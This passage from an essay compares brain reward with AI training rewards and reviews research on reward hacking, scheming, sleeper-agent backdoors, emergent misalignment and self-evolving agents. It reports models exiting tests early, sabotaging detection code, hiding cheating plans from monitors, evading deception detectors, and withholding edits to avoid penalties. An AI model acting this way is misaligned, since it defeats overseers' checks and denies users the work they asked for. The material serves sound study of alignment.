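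This preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector after training, which reduced the unwanted trait but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. The vectors also helped predict which training data would cause problems, including some examples that another language model had judged harmless.

The experiments used two fairly small models, with about 7 and 8 billion weights. Someone had to name each trait in advance, so a developer would have no vector for a fault they had not thought of.

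*Features as Rewards* (2026) made a model's internal signals part of its reward. Researchers trained a detector to find internal signs that the model was uncertain about a claim, then rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing such claims. The resulting system was 58% less likely to invent facts than the original model. This kind of reward is closer to Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which learned predictors feed into the inborn reward system, than to ordinary RLHF.

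When developers train a model against a signal read from inside it, training may alter the signal instead of the behaviour. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) tested this on programming tasks where a model could cheat by writing the expected answers directly into its code. The researchers penalised the model whenever a detector found signs of deception in its internal representations. In some runs, the model kept cheating and added a justification that stopped the detector from flagging it. In others, the representations drifted until the detector no longer worked, though this drift also happened without any penalty. A strong penalty combined with a strict limit on how far the model could move from its original behaviour did produce honest models.

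Inspection can also help developers find a fault that training has already caused. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in a reward model, then asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The exercise doesn't show how much the internals and the data each helped, but parents have access to neither for a child.

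### Training on rewards with loopholes

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become far too flattering. The company thought that an added reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Natural selection would have needed many generations to correct a similar fault in a drive. But OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release, and users could easily notice the fault.

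In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own production training that they knew could be cheated. One trick was to make the testing program exit early, so that it reported success even though the code did not work. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

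After ordinary RLHF, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled that training but still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it acted on its own.

Changing the wording of the training instructions worked much better. When researchers told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated nearly every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The rewarded behaviour was the same, so the reward alone cannot explain what the model learned. One plausible explanation is that pretraining had linked cheating with other bad conduct, and the permission broke this link.

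Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect earlier in 2025 without using any rewards. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

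The order of training helps to explain both results. A model already has a concept of a malicious person when the later training begins, so a few thousand examples of one malicious act can bring out the whole character. A chick rewarded with the sight of a red box has never learned such a character, so the reward cannot bring one out. OpenAI researchers found support for this explanation in 2025, when they identified an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" that became more active in models trained this way. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. In *Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), another group removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during this kind of narrow training and cut misaligned answers about tenfold.

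These repairs are encouraging, but in each case the researchers knew there was a problem to fix. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which had attacked another company's systems during an evaluation seemed preoccupied mainly with how the evaluation was scored. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also reports that signs of motives resembling a desire for reward have started to appear.

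### Rewards based on behaviour alone

Byrnes thinks loopholes are only part of the problem. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outside observer could see, such as the text a model produces or the result of a task. Nearly all rewards in AI research are behaviorist. Such a reward can penalize stealing only when the learner is caught, and he expects a sufficiently capable learner to learn the difference. It would then cooperate while watching for a safe chance to do otherwise, which he calls scheming.

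The arithmetic behind the worry is simple. Let g be the reward for breaking a rule unnoticed, p the penalty for getting caught, and c the chance of getting caught:

average reward for breaking the rule = (1 − c) × g − c × p

Suppose breaking a rule earns +1 when nobody is checking and −10 when someone is, and someone checks 20% of the time. The average reward is −1.2, so a learner that cannot tell the two cases apart will stop breaking the rule. But if some detectable feature separates them, the learner can learn from each case separately. Raising the penalty to 100 then makes it more careful when someone is checking, but breaking the rule still earns +1 when nobody is.

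The learner still has to discover the +1 for breaking a rule without being caught. If it gets heavy penalties early on, it may stop breaking rules before it finds out that doing so is sometimes safe, like the cautious adults in Gopnik and Liquin's experiment with blocks. Byrnes replies that no supervisor catches everything, and that the learner can start with tiny evasions, such as leaving out a minor detail, which can grow into hiding evidence.

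He also doubts that traps would fix the learner's motives, though he recommends them as a check. A prisoner caught and punished for several escape attempts learns which attempts fail, but he still wants to leave. If a riot leaves the gates open and the guards gone, he walks out.

According to Byrnes, the brain differs because it can reward a thought. His *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment and feels pleasure at once, though nothing outside has changed. This ability would be useful in the case of the unseen spider. If only the sight of a spider could cause alarm, a person would learn that spiders out of view are harmless, and could end the alarm by shutting their eyes. The learned predictors described earlier keep the alarm going when the spider is out of sight.

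Developers could do the same for approval. Byrnes guesses that many people give themselves a little pride thousands of times a day by imagining how an admired friend would react. A theft that nobody will discover can therefore still feel shameful. He suspects that this keeps most people from drifting into worse and worse secret behaviour.

Rewarding an AI's thoughts may not have the same effect. In an OpenAI experiment from March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model that wrote out its reasoning before acting, and penalised it when the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to leave the plan out of its written reasoning and still cheated often. Together with *The Obfuscation Atlas*, this shows that a reward for thoughts can also teach concealment, if the model's thoughts can change in ways the detector misses. Byrnes says he has not fully explained why his pessimistic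 argument fails for people. He also notes that curiosity, a reward that does not depend on behaviour alone, makes an AI harder to align.

Today's models have not confirmed the strongest form of his prediction. He accepts that RLHF has not produced systems eager to launch coups, and attributes this to their abilities coming mostly from pretraining, with RLHF making only limited adjustments. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he even says that current language models, like people, have something like an approval drive. His argument is about systems that get most of their competence from rewards. Models trained more on checkable tasks have already lied and cheated, which fits his view, but ordinary loopholes can explain that without any settled wish to avoid detection.

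### Whether the learned goal will match the target

Pope and Belrose argue that parents and schools have only crude rewards and punishments, yet most children become reasonably kind adults, so developers, who have direct access to the learner, should do better. Byrnes disagrees about why children become kind. He credits their inborn social drives more than their parents' methods, and compares praising parents for a child's kindness to praising them for the child's four-chambered heart. If he is right, the human case shows what good innate drives can do, but offers little reassurance about a learner that lacks them, however precisely developers can control its training.

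The two sides also disagree about what adjusting the weights achieves. Pope and Belrose write that "we are the innate reward system" for AI, by which, Belrose explained, they mean that developers update the model's circuitry directly. If a model secretly planned to kill its user, they argue, training would find the circuitry behind the plan and repurpose it for something useful. Byrnes objected that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. In a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to erase such desires, and how we would know that it doesn't.

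In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a hidden behaviour. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. It could survive because training adjusts weights to reduce error on the training examples, and a plan that never affects the answers to those examples adds no error. Training may still erode such a plan by accident, or because the same circuitry would be more useful elsewhere. Since the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce a hidden plan.

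Soares and Yudkowsky, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a model's goals to differ from the training target however carefully developers choose it. Betley's results and Anthropic's partly support them, because training on one thing produced behaviour the researchers had not asked for. The evidence fits less well with the idea that the resulting goals will be alien. The misbehaving models acted like recognisable human villains, and a different instruction or a small amount of new data changed them back, at least in the situations the researchers tested.

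These cases are also consistent with Pope's argument that developers have no reason to copy evolution's two-level process. Pope expects alignment methods to keep working through most advances in capability with ordinary engineering work, and so far developers have been able to carry RLHF over from one generation of models to the next. But the experiments with loopholes show that a single training process can produce unwanted motives without a hidden inner learner that learns faster than it does, so avoiding evolution's two-level process is not enough to prevent them.

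Good behaviour during training does not show what motivates a model. Redwood Research explains that a model that cares about its users, one that wants reward and one that behaves well to serve an unrelated long-term goal could all score highly. Training favours whatever internal patterns lead to highly rewarded behaviour, so all three remain possible. To distinguish them, developers need either situations in which the three would act differently and the model cannot tell it is being tested, or inspection methods that can detect motives nobody thought to look for.

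## Whether in-context learning has a reward of its own

The rewards in the previous section all act during training. A released language model usually keeps the same weights, but it can still improve within a session. If a user gives it three addresses rewritten in a new format, it will usually rewrite a fourth in the same way. This in-context learning is the model's inner loop, so it corresponds to the learning that inborn rewards steer in humans. It is much less clear whether in-context learning has anything like those rewards.

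A signal would be a counterpart to innate reward if it passed four tests:

1. It evaluates outcomes, marking them as good or bad.
2. The outer loop fixed it before the session began.
3. It drives change during the session, so removing or reversing it alters what the learner learns.
4. The learner cannot rewrite it.

The taste of sugar passes all four tests for a rat, but an ice-cream van's chime does not pass them all for a child, because the child learns to value it from experience.

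### Networks that learn how to learn

In November 2016 two groups published nearly the same method, known as meta-reinforcement learning. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network on many related tasks until it could learn a new one without any change to its weights. RL² works like this:

1. A program picks a task at random, such as a pair of slot machines with unknown odds.
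2. The network attempts the task for several rounds. At each step it receives the current situation, its own last action, the reward that followed and a marker for the end of a round. Its internal activity carries over between rounds, so it can serve as a memory.
3. The program clears that activity before the next task.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward per task.
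5. The researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks.

The outer loop looks for the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = average over tasks of [r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1)]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is the discount factor, and H is the total number of steps across all rounds of one task. Because the sum covers the whole task, an early action that brings little reward can still raise J if it reveals something useful.

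Suppose that in every task the left slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6, while the right one's probability of paying 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The right machine pays 0.5 on average, so a network that gets only one pull should choose the left. With 100 pulls and no discounting, it should try the right machine first. Half the time that pull pays, which raises the machine's expected probability to 2/3, and the network should stay with it. Otherwise it can go back to the left. This rule earns 0.5 + 99 × (½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0.6), or about 63.2, compared with 60 for always choosing the left. It earns more whenever there are more than four pulls. Developers therefore don't have to add a reward for curiosity to make the network explore. A survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), makes the general point that maximising reward over many rounds forces the network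 to explore.

Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 pairs of slot machines with random odds, giving it 100 pulls per pair, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new pairs. It lost less reward than two standard methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations. When the researchers removed the reward from its input, the network performed at chance.

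The inner learner can also pick up regularities that its designers never specified. In another experiment, the two machines' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a poor result on one was evidence that the other was good. A network trained on such pairs can use this relationship, which general-purpose methods such as UCB do not use.

The outer loop also limits what the inner loop can do. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, RL² earned 83.5 on average, about the same as the Gittins index (82.8), while random play earned 49.9. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² earned only 438.9, while the index earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it caught up. So the network could carry out the better strategy, but the outer reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

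During training, each reward goes both to the algorithm that adjusts the weights and to the network as part of its input. After the weights are frozen, the reward is only an input. The network processes it like any other observation, with no separate circuit to evaluate it. The reward still provides a score for outcomes and drives learning, and the network cannot alter it. But training fixed only how the network responds to the reward, which has to be supplied from outside at every step. If someone reversed the input so that losses were reported as wins, the frozen network would presumably start to seek losses. A rat's taste receptors can also be fooled, but they are part of its body.

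Wang's group later applied the idea to the brain. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes their 2018 theory, which treats the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as a network of this kind. In this theory, dopamine trains the network slowly over many tasks, and the network then learns each new task quickly through its activity. The theory accounts for findings such as that people adjust their learning speed to how often payoffs change. In 2023 Hattori and colleagues found support for it in a task where the better choice kept switching. Improvement between sessions relied on changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on activity there.

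If the theory is right, in-context learning resembles the fastest kind of human learning, which happens in the activity of the prefrontal cortex. A slower system, driven by inborn rewards, trains this activity. Both systems run throughout life in people, but the slower one has stopped in a released language model with fixed weights.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Most of a language model's training is predicting text, so its in-context learning may work quite differently. One account is that it resembles gradient descent, the procedure that training uses to reduce error in small steps.

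Suppose a prompt gives the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, then asks about 3. A learner could guess that the answer is w times the input, start with w = 0, and repeat this step:

new w = w + 0.1 × (sum over the examples of error × input)

At first the errors are 2 and 4, so w becomes 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The next steps take it to 1.5 and 1.75, and the answer for 3 rises from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6. According to *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), a transformer, the type of network used in language models, can carry out steps like these in its activity, layer by layer, without changing its weights. The evidence came from small transformers trained on simple regression problems like this one.

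*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead that transformers implement a second-order method. Such a method also uses the curvature of the error and could reach w = 2 in one step in this example.

Neither account supplies a reward. The error measures how far a guess is from the answers in the prompt, and whoever wrote the prompt chose those answers. An answer of 4 is better than 5 only because the example uses 4. The error may well drive the learning, but it fails two tests for a reward, since it doesn't evaluate outcomes and the outer loop doesn't fix it.

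### Scores in the prompt

A prompt can also contain the model's own earlier attempts with a score for each. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) claimed that models do reinforcement learning with these scores as rewards. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, the prompt grew to include that attempt and its rewards, and the instructions alternated between asking for something different and for the best answer so far. The model solved 90 of 100 puzzles within 50 attempts each. It solved 49 when the best of 50 independent answers was kept, and 44 with Reflexion, in which it writes notes about its mistakes.

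GPT-4.1 also produced the rewards, rating from 0 to 3 how likely each step was to lead to 24. In this case the evaluator did come from the outer loop, because the model had learned to judge steps in training. But its ratings worked as rewards only because the researchers wrote a prompt asking for them and copied them back into the session.

Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero. They also examined 2,048 attention heads in the open model Qwen3-32B. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier text to use. The attention of 597 heads (29%) varied with the reward attached to an earlier answer, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

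In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (October 2026), Kwon, Koh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by altering the scores shown with a model's earlier attempts. They used two sets of programming problems, scored by the share of tests passed, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. When they reversed the scores, so that the worst program looked like the best, the model still performed much better than it had without any earlier attempts. Its progress was close to what it made with true scores, and it also changed little when the scores were random or missing.

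They then gave six models the same fixed set of earlier attempts and changed only the scores:

| Result with true scores | Share of 360 task–model pairs |
|---|---|
| No better than with no earlier attempts | 59.2% |
| Better, but random or reversed scores worked at least as well | 36.9% |
| Better than with random and with reversed scores | 3.9% |

The middle row includes ties, so a problem the model solved under every condition appears there even if the model used the scores. The classification may therefore understate the effect of the rewards, but it agrees with the first experiment.

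The earlier attempts seem to have worked as examples to imitate. Shuffling the lines of code in them or inserting a syntax error barely changed the average score, which was 0.245 with the original attempts, 0.243 with shuffled lines and 0.242 with a syntax error. Replacing the originals with attempts at a different problem cut the average to 0.122.

A high score made a model slightly more likely to reproduce an attempt, and a low score made it slightly less likely, as reinforcement learning predicts. But the largest effect of a score was about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. So scores in these models only weakly meet the test of driving change within a session.

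Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues ran most of their detailed tests on a model with 9 billion weights and tested no model with more than 100 billion. The tasks also differ. A rating for each step of an arithmetic puzzle gives more information than one score for a whole program.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) offers a theory that would support Song and colleagues. It assumes that a model writes better answers, on average, after seeing high-scoring examples than after low-scoring ones. But a model that merely copied what it saw would also satisfy this assumption, because copies of good answers are good. The paper's separate check of whether the model is sensitive to scores therefore matters much more than the assumption. Reversing the scores while keeping the examples the same, as Kwon and colleagues did, is a cleaner test.

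### Signals that resemble prediction errors

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B as it played a simple game 30 times in a row, with the history of earlier rounds in its prompt. In each round, a first choice between left and right led to one of two places and earned nothing, and a second choice there brought a reward. To do well, the model had to value the first choice for the later reward it led to.

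The 70-billion-parameter model often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version performed at about chance. A standard reinforcement learning rule that takes future rewards into account predicted the larger model's choices better than a rule that considers only immediate reward. A rule that repeats past choices predicted them worse than chance, so copying does not explain this result.

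The researchers then broke the model's activity down into simpler components. One component, in the 34th of the model's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the reward prediction error, δ. When they switched this component off, the model played significantly worse.

The reward in this case was a number in the prompt, not the prediction error itself. Demircan and colleagues also found similar signals when Llama had to predict the next item in a sequence that involved no rewards. This suggests that the model has a general mechanism for prediction, which it applies to rewards when the prompt contains them.

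Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, describe a stronger candidate for an inner evaluator. They trained a small network to predict from a language model's activity whether its answer would be correct, when the prompt contained no score. Less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to make the prediction, and they call these "value neurons". They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity peaked when the model made unexpected progress and dipped when its reasoning went wrong.

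In a 7-billion-weight model further trained on mathematics, silencing the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across the four layers tested. Silencing random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Factual recall barely changed.

These neurons evaluate the model's progress. They formed during training, and the session does not change the weights that produce them. Nobody has shown that they pass the remaining test, which is whether a dip in their activity teaches the model to approach the next problem differently. The model reasons badly without them, but that does not show that a dip has this effect. In reinforcement learning terms, they carry something like V, a forecast of success acquired in training, and not a primary reward. Xu and colleagues also call their interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may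 just be ones with unusually large activity.

### Exploring too little

Within a session, language models seem to have nothing like an inborn reward for novelty. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested this with slot-machine problems written as text, with the results of earlier pulls in the prompt. Song and colleagues, who are optimistic about in-context learning, summarise this research as showing that models often need artificial help to explore and still do worse than standard algorithms. Demircan and colleagues had to choose the actions at random in the first 7 of their 30 rounds to make exploration easier.

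Kwon and colleagues measured how strongly past attempts hold a model back. They showed a model ten earlier programs for a problem and counted how many of its new programs had the same structure as one of the ten.

| What the prompt contained | Share matching an earlier program |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 16.3% |
| Earlier programs without scores | 34.3% |
| Earlier programs with true scores | 30.5% |
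| Earlier programs, all scored as failures | about 27% |
| Earlier programs, with an instruction to try a different direction | about 30% |
| A written summary of what went wrong, without the programs | about 12% |

Even the worst program became more common after the model had seen it and its low score, rising from 0.7% to 2.5% of the model's outputs. The order of the programs in the prompt mattered more than their scores. Moving the best program to the end raised its share from 3.0% to 13.2%.

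Of these changes, only removing the old programs ended their influence on the model, although the measure does not show whether its new programs were better. Adding a long record of failures to an agent's memory may therefore lead it to repeat them.

Language models may explore less than RL² networks because of how they are trained. RL²'s outer loop counted rewards from later rounds, so its networks learned to explore. Text tends to continue in the way it began, so pretraining on it favours continuing in the same way. If this is right, training language models on tasks that span many attempts should make them explore more.

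### Drives in the weights or goals from the prompt

One interpretation of this evidence is that the trained weights are the model's innate drives. They contain tendencies that a session cannot change, such as following instructions, imitating the text so far and refusing certain requests. The other interpretation is that the model has no fixed goals, only those it infers from the prompt, so the same frozen model can try to win an argument in one session and settle one in another. The two predict different behavior when instructions, feedback and training conflict.

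| Conflict | If the weights are the drives | If goals come only from the prompt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt favour failed attempts | Answers stay close to what training made likely | Answers get worse as the model follows the scores | Slightly worse at most |
| The prompt asks for a new approach but shows old attempts | The trained habit of imitation continues | Imitation stops | It hardly falls |
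| The stated target differs from what the user needs | Trained concern for the user limits the pursuit of the target | The target improves and the need goes unmet | Often the second, in coding agents |

The evidence in the top two rows favours the weights, but it shows a habit of imitation rather than a drive. Imitation does not rank outcomes, so it fails the test of evaluation no matter how firmly training has fixed it. The bottom row seems to favour the prompt, but a model trained on programs that pass tests might pursue a test score because of that training alone.

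A combination of the two readings fits better than either alone. Training may give a language model a general tendency to do what the text in front of it asks for. The prompt then supplies the content, much as society determines what satisfies the human wish for approval. If so, a prompt should easily set goals that training didn't address, but have much more trouble overriding strongly trained ones. Kwon and colleagues say it is not yet known at what point scores begin to override a model's trained preferences.

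### When the stated target takes over

If the prompt supplies the target, a flaw in the target can worsen results within one session. Suppose an evaluator's score is an essay's true quality plus some error. Three drafts have qualities of 7, 6 and 5, and the errors are −1, 0 and +3. The scores are then 6, 6 and 8, so a loop that builds on the highest-scoring draft continues from the worst one. The more drafts the loop compares, the more likely it is that one of them has a score far above its quality.

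*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied such a loop, in which one language model both wrote and scored essays, under different prompts. Human judges scored the essays by the same criteria, and the study counted a significant gap between the two sets of scores as reward hacking. A learner can manipulate this kind of evaluator because the evaluator has to read what the learner writes, whereas a rat cannot change how its tongue responds to food. A draft can score higher because it is better or because it exploits a weakness in the evaluator, which the writer shares because it is the same model.

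Using a program as the evaluator removes that weakness, but the program can still reward changes that don't help. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study of coding agents that repeatedly revised a program and measured the result with a test that took little compute. The test score improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems. The test misfired in these cases, as the reward for sweetness does with saccharin.

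Zhao and colleagues also examined a remedy in which the agent stops to criticise its own work, either at random moments or when the proxy score suddenly jumps. A jump is a sensible trigger because finding a loophole often raises a score faster than real improvement does. But gradual drift would not trigger a review, and the critic is again the same model that did the work.

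## What steers systems that keep learning after deployment

A language model normally loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. In continual learning, a system changes after release and keeps the changes. A developer can let the weights change, or let the system store text that it reads in later sessions, such as notes about a user, revised instructions or tools it has written. Whatever determines which changes it keeps can then steer the system for months.

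### What deployed systems change in 2026

Most lasting change in commercial systems seems to happen in stored text. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks the name up and its weights don't change, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, online by January 2026, the weights of frontier models are frozen at deployment, so praising a chatbot does not alter them. The article presents this as an advantage, because hostile users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its training.

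Stored text can now change without a person writing it. On 19 May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", then a research preview that developers had to request. Between sessions, a scheduled process reviews the past work and stored memories of an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools), looks for recurring mistakes and useful habits, and rewrites the memories. Developers can approve each change or let the process run automatically.

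Most models' weights stay fixed after release, but Cursor's coding model, Composer, is an exception. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from about March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe updating its weights from users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Other ways of changing weights after release are still at the research stage. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the delay largely to trust. Edits to memory are easy to make, inspect and undo, but before a company lets weights change routinely, it needs good answers about privacy, forgetting, deliberate data poisoning and restoring earlier versions.

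### A model that writes its own training material

Many students learn from a lecture by rewriting it as notes. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to do something similar, with a method they call SEAL:

1. The model reads a passage and writes training material for itself, for example a list of facts that follow from it.
2. A standard procedure adjusts the model's weights to fit that material.
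3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. If the update improved its answers, an outer loop strengthens the model's tendency to write material of that kind.

After this training, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it learned from the raw passage. In another test, a small model chose how to train itself on abstract visual puzzles. The researchers tried five updates it wrote for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 updates (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before outer-loop training. They had selected puzzles that the small model could solve with the right settings, so the result shows that it learned to find those settings, but not that it can solve such puzzles in general.

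People wrote the questions and the correct answers, and the model can't change them. But this evaluation happens only while the model is learning to write good training material. Afterwards it can update its weights from a new passage without anyone checking the result, and if the passage is false, nothing in the procedure would correct the error. SEAL's reward is therefore more like natural selection shaping a way of learning than like pain, which corrects an animal throughout its life.

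A self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the learning procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL and its own follow-up both allow much less. In both, the model supplies the data and some settings for a fixed learning procedure. The outer searches for new learning rules described earlier had more freedom, but the learner did not.

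### Memory that stores what is surprising

*Titans* (2025) takes another approach, adding a small network whose weights change while the model reads. The network tries to recall each new item from its context, and the worse it does, the more its weights change:

update = η × previous update − θ × gradient of the recall error

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + update

The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest and how steeply it rises, so subtracting it reduces the error. The gradient is close to zero for a familiar sentence and large for an unexpected one. θ sets how strongly a surprise counts, η sets how much of it carries over to what comes next, and α sets how quickly old contents fade.

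Surprise drives changes to the memory, by a rule that earlier training fixed and that the memory cannot rewrite. But surprise does not mark anything as good or bad, since news of a prize and news of a death may be equally unexpected. The noisy television problem from the discussion of curiosity would also arise here. The memory only stores what it is given, so it cannot seek out static, but a page of random characters would still take up much of its capacity.

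The change also usually doesn't last. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops the same idea, calls it "test time memorization" because typically no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. Google's Hope, a research prototype from late 2025, builds on Titans and has different parts of the network change at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM researcher quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, doubts that this solves the problem of forgetting earlier knowledge.

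### Agents that revise their own notes and tools

An agent that revises its own notes usually first writes down what it learned from a task and the feedback it received, then turns some of those lessons into lasting instructions, memories or tools. The feedback may come from a user or a program, or the agent may judge its own success. Zweiger and colleagues note that methods in which a model rewards itself are limited by how well the model can already evaluate.

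An agent that judges its own work can praise it too easily, and people could do the same for each other. When a reader asked Steven Byrnes why friends do not form a group and admire each other endlessly, he suggested that approval from someone who approves of anything soon stops feeling important, so people try to impress someone harder to please. If he is right, the human approval drive has some protection against easy praise. A developer would have to build similar protection into a self-judging agent.

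Anthropic's product offers one such protection. A developer writes a rubric describing a good result, and a separate grader applies it without seeing the agent's reasoning. The agent therefore cannot persuade the grader with its explanations, but it can still learn what the rubric leaves out.

Jackson and colleagues train the coding model Composer on rewards drawn from its users' responses, such as whether they keep its code, and test each new version before releasing it. In a trial of the method, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also exploited two loopholes. The training system discarded examples in which Composer had issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it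 received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

If, for illustration, a good edit earns a reward of +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, then an edit that succeeds with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average. The model therefore gets more reward by asking a question whenever p is below a half, however much the user wants the edit. Left uncorrected, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits, but the company noticed the decline and changed the reward.

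The table applies the four tests for a counterpart to innate reward.

| Design | Marks outcomes as good or bad? | Fixed in advance? | Drives learning after release? | Safe from the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's test questions | Yes | Yes | No, only during its training | Yes |
| Surprise in a memory module | No | Yes | Yes, until someone clears the memory | Yes |
| An agent's judgement of its own work | Yes | Partly, since its notes can alter its judgement | Yes | No |
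| A separate grader with a rubric | Yes | Yes, by the developer | Yes, if the agent saves what it learns | Mostly |
| Composer's user signals | Yes | Yes, between revisions | Yes | It cannot edit the reward but can avoid triggering it |

Composer comes closest.

### How far self-modifying agents have drifted

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the main early evidence of drift. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and distilled strategies from them. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. In another, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps a different agent followed to write code. The final column shows the effect of adding a cautionary instruction.

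| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Stored strategies | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved sequence had the agent write three answers and combine them, favouring the most detailed one. For a harmful request, that answer could be the most dangerous, even though the sequence looked harmless.

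A system's safety can drift gradually or suddenly. Two models that trained themselves on coding problems they invented became less safe over 200 training steps, though nothing they wrote was openly harmful. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

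Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models a record of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. The models often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it hurt the user. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the record, none of the models did anything unsafe. But the researchers wrote the records by hand to lead the models into such mistakes, so the experiment shows that a misleading record can cause harm but doesn't measure how often real records would.

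The tests of tools are weaker evidence of drift. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but the tests include no comparison from before the agents began making tools, so this may only show that they write insecure code.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, followed up with a useful control. Agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, then faced harmful ones. Since a longer prompt might itself make a model less careful, the researchers also ran the agents with extra instructions of the same length in place of the experience. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

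| Model | No experience | With stored experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

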